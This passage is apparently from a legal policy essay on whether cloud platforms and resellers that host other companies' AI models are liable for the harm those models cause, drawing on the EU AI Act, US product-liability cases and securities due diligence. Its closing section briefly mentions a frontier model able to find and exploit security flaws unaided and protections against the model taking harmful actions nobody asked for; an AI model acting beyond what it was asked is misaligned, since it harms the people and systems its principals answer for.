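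The duty to publish a report on release is less clear. It applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model", and to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. Read literally, this could require Google to publish a report when it adds a new OpenAI model to its catalogue. The legislature probably didn't mean that, since large developers must use the report to summarise risk assessments made under their own frameworks, which don't cover other companies' models. But a platform that trains frontier models, unlike a pure reseller, has a reason to take legal advice on this.

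New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach and places duties on large companies that train frontier models, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter than California's. Like California's law, it does not cover a firm that only hosts or resells models. An intermediary should first check how Illinois's SB 315, a related measure, defines a developer. If the definition depends on training a model, a pure reseller is outside it, but a definition that included anyone who supplies a model would cover resellers.

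### One model sold three ways

Suppose a reseller in Dublin sells Claude to European insurers with Anthropic's permission. Two customers have complained about the invented policy clauses described in the previous section. The reseller could sell the model unchanged, fine-tune it on old insurance claims, or sell it under the name "ClaimWise".

| What the reseller sells | Its role under the EU AI Act | Its position under SB 53 |
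|---|---|---|
| Claude, unchanged | Probably none | Not covered |
| Claude, fine-tuned on claims | Probably none, unless the change is significant | Not covered |
| Access to the bare model, renamed ClaimWise | Probably none, but less certain | Not covered |
| A finished ClaimWise application | Provider of an AI system | Not covered |

If the reseller lists Claude unchanged, Anthropic remains the model's provider. An insurer that builds a claims tool with Claude becomes the provider of that tool. The reseller has no role under the Act, so the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone about the invented clauses.

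Now suppose the reseller fine-tunes Claude on a million old claim files of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens in total. If Anthropic had used 30 trillion tokens to train Claude, the threshold would be 10 trillion, which is 5,000 times what the reseller used. Anthropic would almost certainly still be the provider. But the fine-tuning might have made the invented clauses much more common, for example if the old files contained many badly drafted summaries. Hacker and Holweg's proposal would require the reseller to check for such effects before selling the new version.

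Whether a reseller that uses its own name becomes the model's provider depends on what it puts that name on. If ClaimWise is only a renamed connection to Claude, the reseller hasn't developed a model or had one developed for it, and the model was already on the European market. The rebranding rule in Article 25 doesn't make the reseller the model's provider either, because it applies to high-risk systems. The result would be less certain if Anthropic had made the model specially for the reseller and it first reached Europe as ClaimWise, because a company that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market is the model's provider.

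If ClaimWise is a finished application with its own screens and instructions, the reseller is the provider of an AI system. As long as the application only summarises claims, it is probably not high-risk and the duties are light. If the reseller also markets it for setting health premiums, from 2 December 2027 the application will need a conformity assessment, a risk-management system and instructions that describe its known limitations. The reseller would then have to assess the invented clauses as a risk and warn the insurer if it couldn't eliminate them.

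## When an intermediary is liable for harm

A cloud platform with no duties under the AI Act may still have to compensate someone a model has injured. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant invents a policy clause that excludes a heart drug. The insurer refuses to pay for the drug, and the policyholder goes without it and has a heart attack. She has no contract with Anthropic or Amazon, which ran the model, but she can sue them in tort, the branch of law that makes people pay for certain harms they cause. Her chances against Amazon depend on whether it was careless and whether the law counts Claude as a product.

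### Negligence and product liability

To win in negligence, the policyholder must show that Amazon owed her reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this failure caused her injury. If Amazon's support desk had received a string of complaints about invented clauses and done nothing, she would have a reasonable case. If only Anthropic knew about the fault, she would have to argue that a careful platform would have tested for it, which is much harder. (A related claim, negligent entrustment, concerns handing something dangerous to a person who is plainly unfit to have it.)

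An otherwise good case can fail if the claimant can't connect the injury to the careless part of what the defendant did, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The policyholder would have to show that the insurer would have caught the false clause if Amazon had acted on the complaints. Courts often relax this burden when the carelessness is clear. In the American case *Zuchowicz*, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that a jury may conclude that an act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

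Under product liability law, a firm in the business of selling or distributing products is liable for injuries that a defect in a product causes, and so is every other firm in the chain of distribution. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, its design or the warnings that came with it. Lawyers call this strict liability because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, although Ramakrishnan points out that the usual tests for design and warning defects come close to negligence in practice.

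That resemblance doesn't help an intermediary much. A court would judge Anthropic's design, and Amazon would be liable for a defect because it distributed the product. Whether a model counts as a product therefore matters more to Amazon than to Anthropic. The policyholder can accuse Anthropic of careless design either way, but if Amazon did nothing careless, product liability may be her only claim against it.

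In the United States, it is unsettled whether an AI model is a product or a service. A customer who uses a model over a network does not take possession of anything, so each request looks like the purchase of a service. But every customer gets the same mass-produced thing and cannot inspect it, as with a car. The decisions that Ramakrishnan collects reach different results. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app was a product. A California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims against them proceed. In the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on a large language model, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product.

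Even if models are products, product liability covers only models that a firm sells or distributes. If poor security let a thief steal Amazon's copy of Claude and use it to injure people, the victims would have to prove negligence, because Amazon had not sold the model to the thief. The same is true when a developer lends a model to an outside tester or uses it only internally.

Strict liability also excludes most financial losses. In California it covers physical harm to people and property, so it would cover the heart attack. An insurer whose only loss was overpaying claims because of the assistant would have to rely on its contracts or another legal theory.

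### A cloud supplier in court

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, also tested the liability of a cloud provider. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued both the app's maker and Google, which had supplied the maker with cloud services and specialised chips. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

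The judge let two theories against Google go forward. One was that Google was liable as a component supplier. A component supplier is liable if it plays a substantial role in integrating the component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud.

The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services don't count as substantial help. Garcia alleged that the app was built on an earlier model whose dangers Google's staff had identified, and that Google had tailored its services to the app's maker. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge dismissed only the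 claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google disputes them, and ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* quotes the company as saying that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Google also allegedly helped invent the technology, so the case is a poor match for a platform that only hosts a finished model. But the distinction between routine and tailored services could matter to such platforms. OpenAI's models run on dedicated infrastructure at Google Cloud, which might help a claimant argue that Google gave more than routine help. The claimant would still have to prove that Google actually knew of the defect.

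### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, classifies software as a product, alongside electricity and raw materials. DataGuidance's *EU* bulletin highlights Recital 13, which treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer and makes it irrelevant whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. The recital mentions AI systems but not bare models, though courts will probably treat them alike because a model is also software.

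Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that first reach the EU market from that date. A model on sale in Europe before then stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Developers replace their models so often that the new directive should soon cover most models in use, although the 1985 directive will still apply to any old model a customer keeps running.

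Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The policyholder's heart attack qualifies, but a refusal to pay that cost her money without harming her health would not. The insurer can't claim for its own losses.

The directive sets an order in which firms become liable:

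| Who may have to pay | When | Likely example with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whenever the product is defective | The developer, or a firm that sells the model under its own name |
| Maker of a defective component | When the manufacturer of the finished product built the component in or agreed to it | The developer of a model inside another company's application |
| Importer or authorised representative | When the manufacturer is outside the EU | A firm that first supplies an American model in Europe |
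| Fulfilment service provider | When the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Unlikely, since the role involves warehousing and shipping |
| Firm that substantially modifies the product | When it acts outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the product | A reseller that removes a model's safeguards without permission |
| Distributor | When the claimant can't identify any liable firm in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request | A cloud platform, reseller or routing service |
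| Online platform for consumers | On the same terms as a distributor, if it appears to be the supplier | A consumer marketplace for AI applications |

Here "distributor" means anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one isn't limited to AI systems, so Amazon is probably a distributor of Claude in compensation claims, even though it isn't one under the Act.

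A distributor can usually avoid liability by keeping records of its suppliers. If the policyholder asks a reseller who supplied the model, the reseller can name the cloud platform, and she can then ask the platform the same question. A routing service that doesn't record which host answered each request may be unable to name anyone. Naming an American developer may not be enough, because the named firm must be established in the EU unless it is a distributor that supplied the firm being asked, and the directive's definition of a distributor excludes the manufacturer.

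A platform may also be the importer without realising it. If a developer outside the EU reaches European customers only through Bedrock, Amazon may be the first to supply the model in the EU. Amazon would then be liable alongside the developer, even if it gave the policyholder the developer's name.

The separate rule for online platforms will seldom matter for business customers, since it applies only to platforms where consumers buy from traders. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* explains that such a platform can be liable if its presentation leads consumers to believe the platform itself supplies the product.

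The Dublin reseller from the previous section faces more risk under liability rules than under the AI Act. If it sells access to the bare model as "ClaimWise", it presents itself as the manufacturer and is liable as one, although the same change of name probably gives it no role under the AI Act.

Fine-tuning can also make a reseller liable even if it uses far less compute than the European Commission's one-third threshold. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A small amount of training on badly drafted claim files could meet that test. But if Anthropic had authorised the fine-tuning, the change would count as within Anthropic's control, and the reseller would not become a manufacturer by this route.

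The directive makes the policyholder's case easier to prove. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if the defendant refuses, presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. When several firms are liable, she can recover the whole sum from any of them, and no contract can reduce what they owe her.

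A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was in its control. A developer whose own internal report described the invented clauses could hardly prove that. A distributor's knowledge, however, makes no difference under these rules, so a platform that knew about the invented clauses could still avoid liability under the directive by naming the right firm within a month. The policyholder would then have to rely on national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

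### Sellers and online marketplaces in the United States

American courts first imposed strict liability on manufacturers and soon extended it to retailers. In 1964, California's Supreme Court reasoned that a retailer may be the only firm an injured customer can reach, that the retailer can press the manufacturer to make safer products, and that the two can divide the cost in their continuing business.

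Some legislatures later protected sellers that had nothing to do with the defect. The Texas statute excuses a seller that did not manufacture the product unless the claimant proves an exception. The exceptions include cases where the seller altered the product, helped design it, wrote its instructions or actually knew of the defect when supplying it, and cases where the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Colorado, Ohio, Tennessee and Washington restrict sellers' liability in similar ways.

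A platform that lists Claude unchanged would have a good defence under such a statute. The defence would be weaker if the platform had fine-tuned the model, and it could fail under the exception for actual knowledge if the platform had known about the invented clauses.

These rules apply only if the intermediary is a seller, and courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are sellers. The California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) concerned a $12.30 laptop battery that Angela Bolger bought on Amazon's website from a Hong Kong company calling itself "E-Life". Amazon stored the battery, took her payment, shipped it in an Amazon box and kept $4.87. A few months later the battery exploded, and she spent two weeks in hospital with burns. The Hong Kong company never appeared in court.

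The court held Amazon liable because it had placed itself between the vendor and the customer and controlled almost every part of the sale. It found that the old reasons for holding retailers liable applied equally to Amazon. Amazon also could not rely on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish, because Bolger's claim concerned Amazon's own activities.

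Amazon also had some warning about this vendor. It suspended E-Life the month after the sale because of a cluster of safety reports about its laptop batteries, and permanently blocked the account three weeks later. Bolger's battery exploded within a month of the block. Amazon emailed her to stop using it only after she had sued. The earlier reports did not concern her model, and the court did not rely on them, since strict liability doesn't require knowledge. But they show that a marketplace can notice a pattern no individual buyer could see, as a cloud platform can when several customers complain about the same fault.

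In 2021, the California Court of Appeal followed *Bolger* in *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC*, a case about an allegedly defective hoverboard that Amazon had not stored or shipped. Goldman, in *California Court Holds Amazon Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items Amazon Didn’t Fulfill*, objected that the court's reasons would apply to every online marketplace. These marketplaces all deal with the customer, take the order, pass it to the vendor, collect the money and keep a percentage. Cloud platforms that sell other companies' models do the same.

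The Supreme Court of Texas took the opposite view in *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021). A 19-month-old girl had swallowed a battery from a remote control that her father bought through Amazon from a vendor with an address in China, and the battery fluid permanently damaged her esophagus. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote, as it had Bolger's battery. With two justices dissenting, the court held that a seller in an ordinary sale must have held title, or legal ownership, and given it up. The vendor had owned the remote until the sale, so Amazon was not a seller, however much it controlled the transaction. Gieseke wrote in a law firm's note on the case that Texas had sided with most of the courts that had decided the question by then.

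Neither approach fits a hosted model neatly. When the insurer buys access to Claude, nobody transfers ownership of the model. The Supreme Court of Texas accepts that a firm can be a seller without making a sale, for example by renting out scaffolding, but in its past cases such firms held title to the product. Amazon has copies of Claude, but Anthropic presumably owns the model and licenses it to Amazon. If so, Amazon would probably not be a seller under the Texas approach unless a court treated its licence as close enough to ownership.

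The California approach looks worse for Amazon, because Amazon is more involved when it runs the model for every request than when it stored a battery. But one reason in *Bolger*, that the injured buyer may be unable to sue the seller, is weaker here because Anthropic is an American company with billions of dollars in revenue, and the policyholder can sue it directly. That reason would be stronger against a reseller of models from a small developer abroad, or against an unauthorized relay if the customer cannot find out whose model it used.

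### A bill that covers the whole chain

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would settle many of these questions. It has no legal force until a state legislature adopts or adapts it. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product even when customers use it as a service. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration.

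The bill's definition of a distributor includes firms that host a model, resell it, or provide access to it through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests. A firm wouldn't need to hold title, which would remove Amazon's best argument in a state that follows *McMillan*. But the bill doesn't mention statutes that protect innocent sellers, so a state that has one would need to decide which law prevails.

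The definitions have a drafting problem because, read literally, they leave very few distributors. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a frontier model or "makes available" one, including for use by others. A "distributor" is someone other than a developer or deployer who makes a model available to third parties. Amazon therefore becomes a deployer when it makes Claude available to customers, so it can't also be a distributor. The same is true of almost every host and reseller. Perhaps the only distributors left are firms that pass on a model's outputs without giving access to the model.

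The overlap has little effect now because the bill makes distributors and deployers liable on the same terms. It could matter a great deal if a legislature amended the bill to exempt only one group. For example, an exemption for "distributors" that was meant to protect passive hosts might protect almost no one.

The definition of a developer is also a problem, because it includes any person that "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model, and a platform that keeps a model running arguably maintains it. If a court agreed, the platform would be a developer, and possibly also a manufacturer. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since they list hosting as a form of distribution.

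The most important provision for intermediaries is joint and several liability. If a defective model causes harm, a developer, distributor or deployer is liable "to the extent" that its acts or omissions were a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the injury for the law to hold someone responsible. The more natural reading is that proximate cause decides which firms are liable, and that each of them may have to pay the full amount rather than only its own part. This is because the bill lets a firm that has paid recover money from the others according to their shares, which would rarely be necessary if no firm had to pay more than its share.

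Suppose a court awards the policyholder $10 million and assigns 70% of the responsibility to the developer, 20% to the platform and 10% to the insurer. She can collect all $10 million from the platform, which can then seek $7 million from the developer and $1 million from the insurer. If the developer is insolvent, the platform may have to cover the developer's $7 million as well as its own $2 million. The shares depend partly on each firm's access to information about the model's risks, so a platform that knew nothing should get a smaller share, but it may still have to cover the others' shares if they can't pay.

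A platform would therefore contest proximate cause. The false clause would not have existed without hosting, but that alone doesn't make hosting a proximate cause. A platform that offered the model unchanged could argue that the harm came from Anthropic's training and the insurer's failure to check the answer. That would be harder to argue if the platform had ignored complaints. The bill may be more lenient here than California's existing rule, under which a company can be liable just for being part of the chain that supplied a defective product. But the bill leaves existing claims in place, so the policyholder could bring claims under both.

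This rule is in tension with the bill's own findings, which state that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the information that determines whether a model is safe, and that firms further down the chain have limited ability to test it. The Future of Life Institute could reply that joint liability is meant to ensure that the injured person is paid, and that an intermediary can then recover the money from the developer under the rules on contribution. The bill also voids contracts that require others in the chain to indemnify a developer. Contribution protects an intermediary as long as the developer is solvent and the intermediary can afford to pursue the claim, which is more likely for Amazon than for a reseller with ten employees.

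### Who should pay

People who favour liability for intermediaries argue that firms that profit from distributing models should bear some of the cost when those models injure people. Platforms can also refuse to list a model or cut off a customer, and a developer that depends on them for much of its revenue has a strong reason to listen when they demand a fix. California's courts have given much the same reasons for holding retailers liable.

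Opponents reply that a platform can't prevent a fault it doesn't know about, and that liability will make it refuse customers it should serve. Suppose a platform earns $20,000 a year from a hospital's use of Claude, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury leading to a $50 million judgment. If the platform had to bear the full loss, its expected cost would be $50,000 a year, so it would do better to turn the hospital away, even if the hospital and its patients gained $1 million a year from the model. It could raise its price instead, but only if it could estimate the risk, and it knows less about the model than the developer does. In *Amazon Is Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items*, Goldman predicted more broadly that liability like that in *Bolger* would lead to the end of online marketplaces.

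Liability can also discourage firms from finding out about risks. Ramakrishnan observes that when a company tests a product and finds a danger, it creates evidence for a future plaintiff and may face punitive damages because it knew. He thinks strict liability makes this worse, because a company gains by making it harder to prove that its product caused an injury. Under negligence, a firm that chose ignorance could at least be found careless for that choice. He is writing about developers, but a platform has a similar incentive not to keep logs. Without logs, the policyholder may never be able to prove which model wrote the false clause.

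In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman offered a way to judge such disputes. He defined a gatekeeper as someone who can stop another person's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve a company's false accounts. He argued that making gatekeepers liable works under four conditions: direct penalties can't deter serious misconduct, gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to prevent it, they can stop it reliably whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has, and the law can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

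Whether direct penalties are enough depends on whose conduct the platform is supposed to police. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers may be impossible to find or sue, which is a good reason to involve the platform. A large American developer is easy to find and can pay most judgments, so direct liability should give it reason to fix a dangerous fault, unless the possible damage exceeds everything it owns. The case for holding the intermediary liable is again stronger when a court can't reach the model's developer.

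Platforms have some reason to act on their own, since a scandal would drive customers away. That reason is weakest for a risk that they know about but haven't disclosed, because buyers can't consider it when they choose a platform. Amazon and Google have even less reason to act because they own stakes in Anthropic. I doubt that reputation alone would make platforms publicise a fault that few people had noticed.

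Reliable prevention is harder, because a customer whom Amazon turns away can try Google, an unauthorized relay or a model that anyone can download, and a developer whose model Amazon refuses to list can sell it elsewhere. If the same rule bound every large platform, customers and developers would have fewer alternatives, at least for models that only a few companies host. A small reseller has almost no power to prevent harm by refusing a customer, because the customer can usually buy the same model directly from the platform.

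The cost of detecting faults varies most. An intermediary would have to spend a great deal to check a general-purpose model for every fault that might matter to an insurer, a hospital or a law firm, and would repeat much of the developer's work with less information. Reading complaints it has already received costs little, as does noticing that a safety filter on its own servers has failed.

Kraakman's conditions therefore better support holding a platform liable for faults it knew about, introduced or could easily have noticed than holding it liable for every defect in a model it hosts. Negligence law and the Texas exception for sellers with actual knowledge already come close to this. The model bill could produce a similar result if courts applied proximate cause strictly to hosts and resellers. If they applied it loosely, a small reseller that didn't know about the invented clauses could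 owe the policyholder the whole $10 million.

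## Investigating a model before offering it

Before a cloud platform lists another company's model, it can read what the developer has published, ask for more information, pay an outside laboratory to test the model, or run its own tests. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier models clearly require a platform to do any of this. But a court hearing a negligence claim might still ask what a careful platform would have done, and a platform that knows little about a model can't set sensible conditions for selling it.

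### What developers must disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documentation. Regulators can request the first, and Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The second is for firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and Annex XII lists what they must receive. Most large developers also publish a system card.

| Information | Firms building on the model (Annex XII) | Regulators (Annex XI) | System card |
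|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, usage policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| How to integrate the model | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Type and source of training data | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Briefly |
| Training methods and main design choices | No | Yes | Partly |
| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes | Rarely |
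| Test results | Not listed | Yes, in most detail for models with systemic risk | Yes, as the developer selects them |
| Attempts to make the model misbehave | Not listed | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Usually a summary |

Annex XII leaves out the test results, which an intermediary would most like to see. Article 53 partly makes up for this by requiring documentation that gives the receiving firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. If Anthropic knows about the invented policy clauses and omits them, our insurer could fairly argue that it doesn't understand Claude's limitations. But the same provision protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and the developer initially decides what those cover. Developers of open-source models don't owe either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

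Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, a developer that signs the transparency chapter promises to respond, normally within 14 days, when firms building on its model request more information to understand its limitations. A developer that signs the safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and the developer may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

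California's SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redactions are clearly justified, such as removing instructions for getting past a safety filter. But a platform can't tell whether a missing passage contained such instructions or an embarrassing test result. The law requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so the platform can ask more specific questions.

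A firm that only hosts or resells a model has no right to the Annex XII documents and can't complain to the AI Office if the developer withholds them. It gains both rights if it also intends to build a product on the model. For example, EconoTimes reports that Google plans to bring OpenAI's models to its own business assistant and its coding tool, Antigravity. Google would be a downstream provider for those products, so it could request the documents from OpenAI and complain if it didn't get them.

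Even a firm with a right to the documents may not get what it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for hiring software that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist, described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Such software is high-risk under the AI Act, and the company that builds it is responsible for its compliance, including its accuracy and risk management. But the developer of the underlying model holds some of the evidence. Punzi and colleagues conclude that this can leave the software company unable to prove compliance and the employer unable to oversee the tool properly. Their conclusion rests on legal analysis and a simplified example, so it doesn't show how often developers refuse a request.

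### How far to trust a system card

A system card is often the most useful document for a host, because it contains test results and anyone can read it. Its main weakness is that the developer, which wants to sell the model, chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy at AI companies makes their safety claims difficult or impossible to check. It recommends fuller documentation and outside validation, as in aviation, where software makers must keep records that regulators can audit.

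They also argue that these rules have helped aviation innovate by making liability more predictable. That may be so, but flight software has a narrow job, and engineers can specify in advance what it should do. Nobody can do that for everything customers might ask of Claude. An outside auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran the tests in its card and reported them honestly, and the card might still not cover claim files with conflicting policies.

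### Asking and testing

Intermediaries often point customers to the developer's evidence. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page refers readers to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub for more about the model. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, published a table of Astra's benchmark scores, labelled as OpenAI's. These firms may also have tested the model privately, though some had little time to do so. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, and the web-hosting company Netlify offered it the next day with "zero configuration required", according to Netlify's *GPT-6 Astra now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners* (2026). Unless OpenAI had given it early access, Netlify had time to read a system card and try some prompts, but not to investigate the model.

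A platform can also ask the developer for unpublished test results under a confidentiality agreement. This takes little effort and is the best way to learn about faults the developer has already found, but it depends on bargaining power. Amazon can refuse to list a model until it gets an answer, while a reseller that makes the same demand may lose its place in the developer's program. The platform should also negotiate permission to pass serious findings on to buyers, because the agreement may otherwise prevent it from warning them of a danger.

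Outside testers can find faults that the developer missed. They are expensive, and whoever pays them usually decides what they look for. Platforms that list the same model could share the cost, since they need to know much the same things about it.

Testing in-house makes most sense for whatever the platform itself adds, such as its filters, its gateway or a fine-tuned version. Searching for unknown faults in the model is much harder. Suppose Claude invents a clause in one of every 1,000 claim files. If a platform tests it on *n* files, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

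1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With 500 files, that chance is only 39%. The platform would need about 3,000 files to raise it to 95%. If a reviewer takes five minutes to check each answer, testing one model for one fault takes 250 hours. In *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, Morange counts more than 200 models on Google's platform, so the same test on all of them would take 50,000 hours. Software can do some of the checking, but somebody still has to think of testing conflicting policies. If Anthropic has already found the fault, an email asking about it could save most of that work.

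A platform that skips these steps might not be excused just because its competitors skip them too. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it.

The same comparison shows why the answer differs between platforms. Suppose that asking the developer about known faults costs $500 in staff time and reduces the chance of a $50 million injury at one hospital by one in 10,000. Asking prevents $5,000 in expected harm, so a careful platform would ask. A test program that costs $50,000 and reduces the chance by four in 10,000 prevents only $20,000 in expected harm, so a reseller with one hospital as a customer could reasonably go without it. But a platform that serves ten hospitals would prevent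 $200,000 in expected harm for the same $50,000, because it has to test the model only once. Large platforms therefore have good reason to test their most popular models, even if small resellers don't.

### Lessons from selling securities

Securities law has long dealt with firms that sell a product its maker understands far better than they do. When a company offers shares to the public, banks called underwriters usually sell them to investors. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue both the company and the underwriters if the registration statement is false about something important, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. The company is liable even if it was careful. An underwriter, however, can avoid liability through a due-diligence defense if it proves that it investigated reasonably and then had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were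 true. It may rely on the parts that an expert such as an auditor has certified, unless it has reason to doubt them.

Accepting management's word isn't enough. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held a bowling alley builder's underwriters liable because they had relied on management's answers when they could have checked them against the company's contracts and minutes.

Stockbrokers have a related duty when they recommend private offerings, which companies don't have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, set out this duty in Regulatory Notice 10-22 (2010). A broker must reasonably investigate the company, its managers, its business prospects and the claims it makes. The broker must look harder if it notices a warning sign, and can't rely blindly on the company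 for information. If the broker is affiliated with the company, it must make sure the connection doesn't compromise its investigation. A broker that can't get essential information must tell customers so and explain the resulting risks.

A cloud platform could adopt most of this without a new law. Amazon and Google could keep the people who decide whether to list Claude separate from those who manage their investments in Anthropic. They could also disclose when a developer refuses to answer a safety question. When Anthropic sells shares, the underwriters have a strong legal reason to check what the prospectus states about Claude, at least where it matters to investors, but a platform that sells Claude currently has no similar duty.

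A legislature that wanted platforms to investigate could make them liable for a defective model unless they proved that they had investigated it properly. Securities underwriters have a similar due-diligence defense, which they lose if they don't investigate. This rule would give platforms better incentives than strict liability, which can discourage a firm from looking for risks.

The comparison with underwriting is imperfect. Underwriters start from audited accounts that follow detailed public standards, and AI has no equivalent standards or auditors. A prospectus also makes a limited number of claims, so a bank can check them one by one. Much of what can go wrong with a model depends on how the customer uses it, which the platform may not know when it lists the model.

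Investors' losses are also more limited than the harm a model can cause. Section 11 caps most underwriters' liability at the total price of the securities they sold, and an investor can't lose more than she paid for her shares. A $20 request to a model could contribute to an injury that causes millions of dollars in damages to someone who never bought anything. This is a reason to require more investigation than securities law does. It also means that applying the underwriters' cap to model distributors would leave many victims uncompensated.

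The FINRA duty also applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. A broker that only carries out an order that was the customer's own idea doesn't have to investigate the company in this way, and a platform would argue that offering a catalogue is closer to carrying out such an order. That argument is fair for an alphabetical list of 200 models, but weaker when the platform promotes a model on its front page as suitable for insurance work.

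### What model marketplaces did

Sites that let anyone upload a model have been deciding which models to list for longer than the big cloud platforms have. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied three such sites: Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models; GitHub, where programmers share code; and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. They used the sites' policies and public discussions, which show how each company explained its decisions but not what its staff said in private.

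Their opening example is GPT-4chan, a language model. In 2022, the Swiss researcher Yannic Kilcher trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from a part of the 4chan forum known for far-right hatred. He let it post there more than 30,000 times, then put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download or try. A graduate student prompted it four times with harmless text and got a racial slur once and an antisemitic conspiracy theory another time.

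Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy to use. Staff later blocked it altogether. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, so it was working out its rules while people were downloading the model. Kilcher had described the risk in a video, and a few minutes of testing would have confirmed it. The case therefore supports a quick check before listing, but it is poor evidence that platforms can catch subtle faults.

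GitHub hosts code that both attackers and defenders use. In March 2021, it removed a researcher's code for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's email servers while criminals were attacking unpatched servers. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. That June, GitHub changed its policy to generally allow such code but kept the right to restrict it during an active attack. The danger of the code depended on whether people had patched their servers, so GitHub could not have decided once, at the time of listing, whether to allow it.

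Gorwa and Veale found large numbers of nonconsensual sexual images of real people on Civitai, along with images that infringed copyright. The site was still developing its rules as it grew. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from its payment processors, which knew far less about the models than Civitai did but could cut off its income.

Gorwa and Veale argued that these marketplaces fell between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI. The AI Act's rules for developers and its upcoming ban on systems like those on Civitai have partly closed that gap, but not for a site that hosts only the model itself.

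Cloud platforms have less excuse than the marketplaces had for judging a model only after people can use it. Hugging Face receives uploads from strangers and can't get copies back once people have downloaded them. Google, by contrast, chooses which commercial models to offer, negotiates with their developers and keeps the models on computers it can switch off. It can investigate a model before anyone has access, then give a few customers access first.

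### GPT-6 Astra on Google Cloud

A good deal of information about GPT-6 Astra was already public when Google made its announcement on 21 October. On 7 August, OpenAI had warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. It confirmed that rating when it launched Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added protections against both misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model that nobody asked for.

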